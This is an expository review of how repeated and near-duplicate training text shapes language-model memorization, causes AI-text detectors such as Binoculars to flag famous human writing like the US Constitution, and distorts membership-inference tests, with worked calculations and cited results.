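Near-copies of a passage strengthen a model's memory of the original. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into a book. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tested whether the ratio of its loss to a reference model's loss distinguished the original passages from new ones.

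| Versions inserted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original alone | 0.59 |

Nine versions with four changed words each thus had nearly the same effect as nine exact copies. Even versions with a third of their tokens replaced contributed to the effect. Fine-tuning on 100 books differs greatly from pretraining, and the absolute values depend on the learning rate, but the training conditions are the same across the rows being compared.

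Near-copies are also common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one version that differed by no more than four tokens. For 10% of them, there were as many such versions as exact copies, so counting only exact copies would miss half of the occurrences. This also confounds the earlier studies, since a sequence with few exact copies may have many near-copies.

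Adding the exact text still has a detectable effect when near-copies are already in the training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tested the effect of one insertion when the data already held eight related copies. On a scale where 0 is chance, the test detected the added text with an advantage of 0.83 when the eight copies had different endings, and 0.74 when they were exact copies. The test covered only 85 passages in a small model, but it suggests that the effect of repetition keeps growing after the first few copies.

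Wei and colleagues came across near-copies by accident in their work on the Hubble models. Many items in ELLie, a benchmark on sentences with omitted words, share their first sentence with other items. Random assignment put some of these items in the perturbed models' training data and others in the control group. The perturbed models then answered more than half of the control items correctly, whereas the standard models, trained without the insertions, answered almost none. The team concluded that the control items no longer served as a control and that they could not use ELLie to study corpus size.

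A model trained on text repeated in different words can memorize the facts rather than the wording. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that another model had rephrased for each repetition. When given all but one detail of an original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased biographies picked the missing detail from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. The model trained on rephrased biographies did better when given only the person's name. However, training on rephrased MMLU questions did not help the models answer the originals.

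### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Because several routes lead to the same verbatim output, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the output by its likely cause. They started from every 64-token sequence in the Pile whose second half a Pythia model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then applied simple rules:

- *Recitation*: the sequence has at least six copies in the corpus.
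- *Reconstruction*: it has fewer copies but follows a repeating or counting pattern.
- *Recollection*: it has fewer copies and no such pattern.

The threshold was six copies because the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized sequences differed most at that number. Among very common sequences, the two perplexity distributions were nearly the same, so perplexity no longer indicated which sequences the model could recite. Using a threshold of 1 or 10 copies did not generally improve predictions of memorization.

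For each class, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to predict which sequences a language model would memorize. Sequences with predictable continuations were more likely to be memorized in all three classes. Additional copies made recollection more likely but hardly affected recitation, and rare tokens made recollection less likely. Unusual openings were associated with recitation and recollection but not with reconstruction, perhaps because an unusual opening leads to only one continuation, while a common one can start many templates. The finding for recitation is uncertain, because the paper's separate statistical tests link recitation to predictable openings instead.

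The finding that copies beyond the first five hardly matter conflicts with the controlled experiments, where most of the rise in recall comes after 16 exposures. One likely reason is that some sequences in natural data appear thousands of times, and the most copied ones are different kinds of text from the rest, which can hide the effect of repetition in a regression. The five-copy threshold is useful for sorting examples, but further exposure still matters beyond it.

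In Pythia's largest, 12-billion-parameter model, recitation accounts for 84% of the memorized sequences, recollection for 13% and reconstruction for 3%. (These shares are calculated from the paper's counts, which do not match its stated percentages for that model.) From the 70-million-parameter model to the largest one, recited sequences increased about fourfold, recollected ones more than thirteenfold and reconstructed ones less than twofold. Even the smallest model could continue most simple patterns.

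### Text reproduced after little or no exposure

Prashanth and colleagues give examples of text that a model can reconstruct after little exposure. One is the numbers from 181 to 202, which appeared twice in the corpus. Another, which appeared once, lists seasons of a Turkish football league, with only the years changing. In a third, from a C program, each line defines a flag with the next number and shifts a bit one place further. A model can complete all of these by following the pattern, whether or not it trained on the document. By contrast, a standard list of Java methods from automatically generated documentation appeared 18,963 times. The models memorized a larger share of code than of prose in all three classes.

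Some of the recollected sequences look like undetected members of the other classes. One is a program with functions numbered 5 and 6 that are otherwise identical, a pattern the automatic test missed. Another is a Bible passage with four exact copies but many close translations.

Huang and colleagues examined such cases by hand. Of the sequences that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. Among the remaining 6%, they found no convincing case of memory from a single exposure:

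| Explanation | Share of the rare sequences |
|---|---|
| A template, with the variable part usually given in the prompt | 54% |
| A variant, in spacing, punctuation or wording, of other text | 21% |
| A number series or other repeating pattern | 17% |
| A combination of frequent phrases | 8% |

In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the sequence could already produce it, because the model had learned the pattern, or other versions of the text, from other training data.

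They also tested single exposure by inserting new passages once. At best, the same model then reproduced an average of 12 tokens, and only 5 if the passage was in random order. These tests used batches of 128 examples, and recall fell as batches grew. Pythia's pretraining used batches of 1,024, so a single exposure there would have led to even less recall. The result may not hold for much larger models.

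Finding a recited passage in only one document doesn't prove that the model memorized it from one exposure, because the passage may begin with wording that many other documents share. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traced copied passages in the output of Comma, an open model trained on openly licensed text. When Comma was given no prompt, 40% of the copied passages began with 50 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in the training data, and only 18% began with 50 tokens that occurred once. Yet half of the passages occurred only once in full.

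## Why famous human writing is flagged as machine-written

In 2023, screenshots circulated of AI detectors classifying the US Constitution as machine-written. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reports results from three detectors. GPTZero, which is marketed to educators, rated a section of the Constitution as "likely to be written entirely by AI". Its rival ZeroGPT gave a similar result, and a classifier from OpenAI returned "unclear". Passages from the Bible were also flagged as machine-written.

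GPTZero's creator, Edward Tian, told Ars Technica that the Constitution appeared repeatedly in the training data of many language models, so they learned to generate similar text. GPTZero flagged the Constitution because it looked for text that models were likely to generate. This explanation is plausible, since controlled experiments show that repeating a text in training lowers a model's loss on it. But a few screenshots aren't enough to establish how often such errors happen, how many copies it takes to cause one, or whether something else about the text contributes.

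### From a loss threshold to Binoculars

The simplest detectors rely on low loss alone, but in 2023 GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", a measure of how much the writing varies across a document. Heavy repetition of a text in the training data can lower both, because a memorized text is easy to predict from beginning to end.

In *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, Emi (2025) coloured the words of the Declaration of Independence according to how well GPT-2 predicted them. Nearly all were easy to predict, and the first sentence, which is the most widely reproduced, was the easiest. Emi gives no figures and works for Pangram, which sells a different kind of detector. Still, repetition in the training data would make the first sentence easier to predict than the rest.

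A loss threshold also misses machine text on unusual subjects. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a loss of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text in their data, because a detector that doesn't see the prompt has no reason to expect a capybara. Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions, Falcon-7B-Instruct. It has four steps:

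1. Compute the text's loss under Falcon-7B-Instruct.
2. At each position, take the probabilities that Falcon-7B gives to all possible next tokens, and compute the loss that Falcon-7B-Instruct would have on average if the next token were drawn from them.
3. Average these expected losses over the text. The result is the cross-entropy between the two models.
4. Divide the loss by the cross-entropy, and flag the text if the ratio is below 0.901.

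If p_i(v) and q_i(v) are the probabilities that Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct give to token v at position i, the score for a text of L tokens x_1, …, x_L is

B = [−(1/L) Σ_i log q_i(x_i)] / [−(1/L) Σ_i Σ_v p_i(v) log q_i(v)].

The denominator estimates how surprising the text would be if a model had picked each next word in the same context. A strange subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect largely cancels out. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, whereas human text averages around 1.

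The correction helps most when false positives must be very rare. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the loss alone detected 65% of machine-written news articles and 78% of machine-written student essays, while Binoculars detected 95% and 98%.

### When both models are sure of the same word

Dividing by the cross-entropy only partly corrects for a predictable context. Suppose that both models consider eight words equally likely at some position. Whichever of them comes next, the loss and the cross-entropy are both 2.08, so the ratio is 1. With only two equally likely words, both numbers drop to 0.69 and the ratio is still 1. The correction works perfectly in this example because the easier context lowers the numerator and the denominator by the same amount.

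Suppose that both models give a probability of 0.95 to one word and 0.001 to each of 50 others. If the next word in the text is the likely one, the loss is 0.05. The cross-entropy is 0.39, because it also averages in the 5% of cases in which a model would have picked one of the other words, each with a loss of 6.9 nats. The ratio of loss to cross-entropy is 0.13.

That baseline would be fair if the most likely word came next 95% of the time, as the models' probabilities imply, but in a memorized text it comes next every time. The more confident the models are, the lower the ratio gets, so the correction is weakest for the texts that models have memorized best. A text can be flagged even if only part of it is memorized. If half its positions are like this one and the other half offer eight equally likely words, the average loss is 1.07 and the average cross-entropy is 1.24, which gives a score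 of 0.86, low enough for Binoculars to flag it.

### Eleven famous texts

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 texts that language models were likely to have memorized. The losses and cross-entropies are in nats.

| Text | Loss | Cross-entropy | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.6680 | 0.8789 | 0.760 | yes |
| "I Have a Dream" speech | 1.0000 | 1.2344 | 0.810 | yes |
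| Excerpt from the *Cosmos* series | 2.3906 | 2.8281 | 0.845 | yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.1172 | 1.2188 | 0.917 | no |
| Quotation from Oscar Wilde | 2.9219 | 3.0781 | 0.949 | no |
| Excerpt from *White Night* | 2.6875 | 2.8125 | 0.956 | no |
| "Wish You Were Here" | 2.5000 | 2.5938 | 0.964 | no |
| Excerpt from a Harry Potter book | 2.5938 | 2.6875 | 0.965 | no |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 2.7188 | 2.7500 | 0.989 | no |
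| Excerpt from *Crime and Punishment* | 2.8750 | 2.9063 | 0.989 | no |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.2969 | 3.2656 | 1.010 | no |

The Constitution scores 0.6680/0.8789 = 0.760, almost as low as GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara. Its loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.95, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words at each step. The cross-entropy is also low, but not low enough to bring the ratio above 0.901.

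Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" has a loss close to that of the "I Have a Dream" speech and a nearly identical cross-entropy, but it isn't flagged as machine-written. Hans and colleagues describe it as confidently classified as human, which seems overstated. With the same cross-entropy, a loss of 1.098 would have been enough to flag it, only 0.019 nats per token below its actual loss. This narrow margin makes the song weak evidence that the correction protects famous songs, because any cut-off can separate texts with similar scores.

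The Constitution and the speech have the two lowest losses and the two lowest scores, as the memorization explanation predicts. The Dylan songs also support it. "To Fall in Love with You" was never released, and its loss is about three times that of "Blowin' in the Wind". Using the same writer removes some differences of style, but far from all.

The *Cosmos* excerpt was flagged even though Falcon clearly wasn't reciting it. Its loss of 2.39 is even higher than the capybara paragraph's. Its wording was still easier to predict than expected from the cross-entropy, perhaps because polished popular science resembles the prose that instruction-trained models produce. *A Tale of Two Cities* has one of the best-known openings in English, but its first chapter has a loss of 2.72 and passes comfortably as human-written. One likely reason is that people quote the first sentence far more often than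 the rest of the chapter.

Three flags out of 11 texts are too few to give a reliable error rate. The texts aren't a random sample of famous writing, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6% to 61%. The table also doesn't show how often Falcon trained on each text, so fame is only a proxy for repetition. A better test would score passages that researchers had inserted into the training data a known number of times, as with the Hubble models, and check whether the ratio falls as the number of copies increases.

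With a lower cut-off, Binoculars would flag fewer of the famous texts. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) set the cut-off near 0.80 so that Binoculars would flag 0.1% of a varied set of human texts. At that level, the *Cosmos* excerpt would pass and the speech would narrowly pass, but the Constitution would still be flagged. The lower cut-off also missed 24.5% of unedited machine text.

### When a memorized text counts as machine text

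Hans and colleagues argue that the Constitution's score is not simply an error, because Binoculars estimates whether a similar language model could have generated a text, and a model could certainly have generated the Constitution. They write that flagging memorized text may be acceptable or even desirable for plagiarism detection, but undesirable for removing machine text from a training corpus.

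The argument holds if the user wants to know whether a model could easily supply a text. If a student submits a famous speech as their own work, the teacher has a problem whether it came from a chatbot or a website. But even then, a search engine would be more useful than a detector because it would find the source.

Judging who wrote a text depends on how much more probable the text is if a machine produced it than if a person did, and on how common machine text is in the setting. Binoculars does not estimate how often people produce a given text. For the Constitution that probability is high, because people have been copying it for more than two centuries. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on the mathematics of detection, raises the more general problem of what a text can reveal about how it was produced. If a person copies the Constitution from an archive and a model recites it, the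 two texts can be identical, and no detector that uses only the text can tell them apart.

A developer who used Binoculars to remove machine-written pages from a corpus could delete the Constitution and other heavily reproduced documents while keeping obscure writing from the same period. A student's essay that quotes a long passage from the Constitution could also be flagged, because the quotation lowers the essay's average loss even if the rest is original.

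### False alarms on ordinary writing

Fame can't explain most false positives, because most people whose writing is checked by a detector haven't submitted a famous text. *Who Wrote This?* recounts a 2023 study in which seven detectors available at the time had an average false positive rate of 61.3% on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. A limited vocabulary and simple sentences can lower a text's loss even when its wording isn't repeated in the training data. The detector Binoculars avoided this problem on another collection of learners' essays, where Hans and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.67%, with or without grammar corrections.

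Binoculars did much worse on social media. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on Reddit comments from 2019, when machine-written comments were very unlikely. Binoculars flagged between 14.6% and 21.4% of the comments, depending on the forum. RADAR, a classifier trained against a model that paraphrases text to avoid detection, flagged between 40% and 73%. Binoculars did not flag a larger share of comments from 2024, which suggests it was mostly reacting to something other than machine authorship.

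Cui and colleagues found only 3 false positives among 1,000 human Reddit posts. They used a stricter cut-off than the standard one, which Dutta and colleagues presumably used. The two sets of posts may also differ. The audit included comments only slightly longer than 50 tokens, and in preliminary tests its detectors were even less reliable on shorter ones. A detector's false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off and the kind of text tested.

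Wikipedia is a useful test of the repetition explanation because developers have often trained on it several times. Emi writes that perplexity-based detectors very often mistake its articles for machine text, but gives no counts. Cui and colleagues found that Binoculars, at the strict cut-off, flagged none of 1,000 human-written Wikipedia texts, which puts the false positive rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The Binoculars result makes sense if a few passes over an article lower its loss only slightly. Most passages in a well-represented source can still appear only a handful of times during training, whereas the Constitution's wording recurs across thousands of pages.

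### Source code

Code poses a related problem because a language's syntax determines many of the tokens. After a Java programmer has typed "for (int i = 0; i <", most of the rest of the line follows a convention. A person and a model will often write the same thing, and it will have a low loss in both cases. Common libraries, licence headers and generated files add verbatim repetition. Even held-out GitHub code overlapped heavily with the Pile's training data.

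Suppose a human and a machine each write a program in which 80% of the tokens are conventional, with an average loss of 0.05 in both programs. The remaining tokens, such as variable names and comments, have an average loss of 2.5 in the human's program and 1.5 in the machine's. The overall averages are then 0.54 and 0.34, so the conventional tokens reduce the gap from 1 to 0.2. If another human program has the same losses but is 90% conventional, its average is 0.295, which is lower than the machine's. Any threshold that flags the machine's program for low loss would also flag this human program.

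Dividing by the cross-entropy doesn't reliably solve this. When two models are both nearly certain of a bracket or keyword and the programmer writes it, the ratio drops, as it does for a memorized speech. A detector would do better to focus on tokens where the programmer had a real choice. Hans and colleagues did not test source code, so their cut-off and error rates may not apply to it.

Rigid prose can cause similar errors. In an older FAQ, GPTZero acknowledges that its classifier sometimes flags "highly procedural text" and recommends using it on more descriptive passages. But some formulaic writing is less rigid. Binoculars flagged none of 1,000 human-written recipes at the strict cut-off, although recipes follow a familiar pattern.

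### Whether trained classifiers avoid the problem

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing, and doesn't have to use loss. If it wrongly flags the Constitution, its developers can add the Constitution to the human examples and retrain it. Pangram does this systematically through hard-negative mining, which finds human texts that the classifier gets wrong and adds them to its training data. Emi credits this kind of learning with reducing Pangram's false positive rate from 2% to 0.01%.

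Recent tests of AI-text detectors find low error rates. Epoch AI, a research organization, collected 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known writers, all published before 2022, and ran them through the detector versions available in June 2026.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 3.8% |

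Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were in fiction. A detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, so the test cannot confirm claims of one error in thousands. The passages came from bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, whose work may well have been in training data but was not the kind of text that thousands of other pages reproduce.

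*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, also found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from RAID, a detection benchmark. False positive rates depend on which verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low rates for both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT when only a verdict of "AI" counted. Also counting "mixed" verdicts (part human, part machine) raised Pangram's rate a lot but GPTZero's only somewhat. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts counted as well. How mixed verdicts are counted could matter for an essay with a long quotation.

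GPTZero's improvement is hard to attribute to a particular method. Epoch AI describes the detector as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while GPTZero describes version 5.0 as an "end-to-end deep learning" system with a false positive rate below 0.03%. GPTZero's description doesn't mention famous texts. Emi explains why other detectors flag the Declaration of Independence but doesn't give Pangram's verdict on it. The companies' figures therefore don't show how their detectors treat famous writing.

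The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* reports informal checks on books that found no false positives by Pangram. The passages Pangram flagged turned out to be text that a Mistral AI model had wrongly added to the books. In the same post, ZeroGPT flagged the Texas Declaration of Independence. These are one person's checks, but they suggest that the 2023 error persists in some products and is not inevitable.

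Trained classifiers, by contrast, can misjudge text unlike their training examples. In *MAGE* (2023), a large benchmark study, the best classifier misclassified 61.95% of human texts from subjects and genres it had not trained on. Its AUC was still 0.93, so it usually ranked machine text above human text, but its threshold was in the wrong place. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. Its AUC was 0.292, so it usually ranked human text above machine text. Since Kazakh is much rarer than English on the web, heavy representation in pretraining data is unlikely to be the cause.

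Formatting can also mislead a classifier. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing typical of human ones, without changing a word. This reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct verdicts on arXiv abstracts, after subtracting the effect of a similar edit that kept the machine style. (The 20–27% in the paper's abstract matches the average drop in the detector's score, not the share of reversed verdicts.) Such a detector might therefore give different verdicts on two copies of a famous speech if websites had laid them out differently.

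### Measuring the probability of repetition

Another approach keeps the language model but asks it for a different probability. Nassif and Cooper, in *Telescope*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measure how likely a model thinks it is that the last token will immediately occur again. After "the supreme law", for example, they take the probability of a second "law". The score is

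−(1/L) Σ_i log M(s_i | s_1, …, s_i),

where M is the model's probability and s_i is the token at position i. In ordinary loss, the model sees only the tokens before s_i. Here it has already seen s_i and has to give the probability of repeating it. Machine text tends to make such repetition less likely, so the detector flags high scores. The researchers attribute the difference to habits that models acquire early in training and never fully lose.

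Nassif and Cooper tested the idea on the training data of SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on both human web pages and machine-written textbooks. The model had trained on all the texts, so membership could not explain a difference between the two groups. The new score separated them with an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.952 for perplexity and 0.769 for Binoculars. The perplexity result also means that being in the training data is not enough to make a human page look machine-written. But the experiment used ordinary web pages, so it does not show how the score would treat a text with thousands of copies, such as the Constitution. Nassif and Cooper also list poetry and some news as weak points.

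Despite its high AUC, the method also did poorly on a strict test. Cui and colleagues ran it with Falcon on 600 machine-written documents, most of them edited to avoid detection, at a cut-off meant to flag 0.1% of human texts. It caught one document, while Binoculars caught 41% and a classifier trained on the same benchmark caught 83%. Binoculars and the classifier each flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts. When the researchers replaced Falcon with a pair of newer models from Google's Gemma 4 family, Binoculars caught fewer than 1% of the machine-written documents, so a score that works well with one pair of models has to be tested again with each new pair.

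## How common text distorts tests for membership in training data

Membership tests, like detectors of machine writing, start from low loss. Researchers have proposed several scores that correct the loss for text that is easy for any model to predict, such as text with simple grammar, common words or internal repetition. None of these corrections reliably removes the effect of the same wording appearing in many other places in the training data.

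### Six membership scores

Duan and colleagues tested five widely used scores. Each is a number computed from a text x and a model M, and the auditor calls the text a member if the number falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the loss itself, L(x; M), which doesn't correct for causes of low loss other than membership.

The reference score subtracts the loss under a second model:

L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref).

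One membership test subtracts a reference model's loss on a text from the tested model's loss, to remove the effect of whatever makes the text easy for both models, and treats a low score as evidence of training. For this to work, the reference model must predict the language about as well as the tested model without having trained on the text. An encyclopedia article seldom meets the second condition, since most developers train on Wikipedia. Suppose that training on an article lowers the tested model's loss on it from 2.00 to 1.85, and the reference model's from 2.10 to 1.95. If only the tested model trained on the article, the score is 1.85 − 2.10 = −0.25. If both did, it is 1.85 − 1.95 = −0.10, the same as if neither had. The test can also wrongly indicate membership. If the tested model trained on hundreds of pages containing a speech and the reference model trained on none, the score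 will be very low even for a copy that neither model trained on.

Good reference models are hard to find. Duan and colleagues tried eight, and most gave poor results. The best overall was a StableLM model whose training data overlapped heavily with the Pile, and it did much worse when they tested OLMo models instead of Pythia. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* that it is difficult to establish whether a reference model has itself memorized the text.

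The zlib score needs no second model. It divides the loss by the size of the text in bytes after compression with zlib, a standard compression program:

L(x; M) / zlib(x).

A page that repeats one line twenty times compresses to a very small size, which raises its score and makes it look less like a member of the training data. But zlib only finds repetition within the text. The opening of the Declaration of Independence compresses about as well as an unpublished passage in the same style, so the correction doesn't account for its fame.

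The neighbourhood score compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself:

L(x; M) − (1/n) Σ_j L(x̃_j; M),

where x̃_1, …, x̃_n are versions in which BERT, a model that fills in blanks, has replaced about 5% of the text. The versions share the original's subject and style, so the subtraction should cancel any ease or difficulty that comes from these. With a famous text, however, the exact wording is what recurs elsewhere. Changing a word in the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* raises the loss no matter which edition the model trained on.

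Even obscure sentences tend to have lower loss than altered versions of them. Nik Khah replaced one word with a near-synonym in each of 92 sentences from the training data, nearly all from the middle of well-known novels. The original had the lower loss in over 90% of the pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token. The gap was no larger for sentences with a hundred copies in the training data than for those with one, so it arises mostly because the author's word fits better than the substitute.

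Min-K% looks only at the hardest part of a text. It averages the negative log-probabilities of the k% of tokens that the model found least likely, with k usually set to 20:

(1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where S is the set of those tokens. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, whereas in a member even the hardest words are fairly predictable. Leaving out the easiest 80% also reduces the influence of function words and stock phrases. In a passage that thousands of pages quote, though, hardly any word is surprising, so every copy looks like a member.

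Unseen text in plain language can cause the same error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an unseen text containing words like "boys" and "great" and a training text containing "erudite" and "conundrum". The hardest words of the unseen text have an average log-probability of −0.88, against −2.94 for the training text, so Min-K% picks the wrong one as the member. Their own method, DC-PDD, therefore takes account of how common each word is. For each token it computes

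α_i = −p(x_i) × log f(x_i),

where p(x_i) is the probability the model gives the token in its context and f(x_i) is the token's share of a large public corpus. The score is the average of α_i over the first occurrence of each token, with a cap so that a few tokens cannot dominate it. Here a high score indicates a member. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "the", which might make up 5% of the corpus, the token contributes 2.7. A one-in-a-million word with the same probability contributes 12.4 before capping, because confidence in a rare word is more informative.

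But the frequency of single words doesn't reveal which phrases are common. In "we hold these truths to be self-evident", the last word is rare in general, but almost any model gives it a high probability here. The correction then makes the famous phrase look more like a member. The correction's effect also depends on the cap, which Zhang and colleagues set to 10 for books but to 0.01 for Wikipedia articles and patents. At 0.01, the one-in-a-million word reaches the cap once the model gives it a probability of 0.07%, and "the" does so at 0.33%. The score is then close to the share of distinct tokens to which the model gave more than a very small probability, and word frequency hardly affects it.

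### False success from mismatched samples

To test whether a score works, researchers need known members and non-members. If the two groups contain different kinds of text, a score can appear to work without detecting membership.

Suppose 80% of the members are code and 20% are news articles, while 80% of the non-members are news articles and 20% are code. All the code has a lower loss than all the news, and training on a text doesn't change its loss. An auditor who calls every low-loss text a member is still right 80% of the time. The AUC is also 0.80. In 64% of random pairs of a member and a non-member, the member is code and the non-member is news, so the loss ranks them correctly. In 32%, both are the same type of text and the ranking is correct half the time on average. In the other 4%, the ranking is wrong.

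The auditor could have done equally well by searching for curly brackets, which are common in code. Calculating the AUC separately for code and news would reveal the problem, since it is 0.5 for both. The same threshold is right only 50% of the time on a new collection in which half the members and half the non-members are code. If the members were mostly news instead, the AUC would be 0.20, so a mismatch in text type can also hide a real effect.

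Even members and non-members from a single source can differ in how much of their wording is common. This difference can distort a membership test in much the same way as comparing code with news, which few researchers would do by accident.

### What happens when non-members share less wording

Duan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying the five scores to Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the deduplicated Pile. For each of seven sources, they tested 1,000 members from the training part and 1,000 non-members from the held-out part. Only GitHub code had an AUC above 0.6.

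Even these held-out texts shared much of their wording with the training data, about a third of their 7-grams for Wikipedia and three quarters for GitHub. The researchers then repeated the test, admitting only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%. These are the AUCs for the largest model:

| Source | Score | Ordinary non-members | Low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | loss | 0.516 | 0.666 |
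| GitHub | zlib | 0.690 | 0.908 |
| GitHub | reference | 0.559 | 0.615 |
| arXiv | loss | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| Biomedical papers | loss | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Biomedical papers | reference | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| Web pages | loss | 0.516 | 0.574 |

Both columns used the same model and scores, so the improvement came from the choice of non-members. One explanation is that a non-member made up largely of wording from the training data is in a sense partly a member, so removing such texts gives a clearer contrast. Another is that a GitHub file that shares little with other code is unusual and would be hard for a model to predict in any case. The small gains of the reference score favour the second explanation, because an unusual file is hard for both models to predict and the subtraction removes most of the difference.

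The second explanation may also apply to GitHub's relatively high AUC in the first column. To keep near-copies of training texts out of the test, Duan and colleagues had already excluded non-members with more than 80% of their 13-grams in the training data. Code is so repetitive that even this limit excluded much of the typical code and left mainly unusual code.

Choosing non-members by date has a similar effect. When the researchers used Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members, average overlap fell to 13.9% and the AUC of the reference score rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Setting a threshold on such data can lead to more false positives than expected. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the new articles as members wrongly flagged 9.8% of the ordinary held-out ones.

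### Altered members and near-copies

The raw loss works better on text with very many copies. Nik Khah counted exact copies of sentences from the middle of six novels and compared these sentences with unseen ones from the same sources. The AUC of the loss was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, with overlapping margins of error. The test reached 0.83 on the famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies, but an auditor has little need for a test to establish that a model was trained on lines this common.

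Duan and colleagues found that the reference score flagged lightly edited training texts as members less often than texts the model had never seen. They altered members, counted the results as non-members, and used a threshold at which the score flags 10% of genuine non-members. After they replaced a single token with a random one, the score flagged only 0.7% of the arXiv texts and 0.6% of the Wikipedia texts. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, it flagged 4.0% and 8.2%.

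A privacy auditor would want to catch such texts, but the alterations are artificial. A random token makes no sense in its new place, so it raises the loss even if the model has memorized all the text around it.

Real near-copies read naturally, and they cause false positives in membership tests. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* describes an experiment with 200 news articles that other outlets had published in slightly different versions. The researchers fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model, deciding at random whether each training set included the exact article. They set a separate threshold for each article, intended to give a 1% false positive rate when neither the article nor a near-copy was in the training data. When only a near-copy was present, the test wrongly identified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies,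 the false positive rate was close to 1%.

Deduplication didn't solve the problem. The researchers removed near-copies with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the model, this time aiming for 5% false positives with a simple loss threshold. The false positive rate was 92% for articles whose remaining near-copies had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% for those between 0.7 and 0.8. Paraphrases with little shared wording raised it only to 10%. Fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than one exposure during pretraining, so a single near-copy in a pretraining corpus should have far less effect, but thousands of near-copies of a speech could still have a large one.

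The overall false positive rate depends on how many non-members have near-copies. If 5% of them do, and the two rates are 99.7% and 1%, the overall rate is

0.05 × 99.7% + 0.95 × 1% = 5.9%.

The rate of false accusations is nearly six times what the auditor intended, and 84% of them concern texts with near-copies. An auditor who calibrates the test only on texts without near-copies would not notice the excess.

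### Guessing membership without the model

A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone, without access to the model under test. If members and non-members come from the same distribution, it should do no better than chance. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such classifiers for eight published test sets and beat the best reported membership test on every one. The table gives five of the results.

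| Test set | Measure | Best reported test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | true positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | true positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | true positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | true positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

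Das and colleagues deliberately used crude methods. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017, and its non-members are from after 2022. Checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, and a classifier that counted words identified more of them. For the arXiv papers, they looked at the years of the works cited and guessed that a paper was a member if all were before 2022. Even papers from neighbouring months differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as those from February to mention GPT-4, which was released in March, or to contain a tag from a conference whose deadline had just passed.

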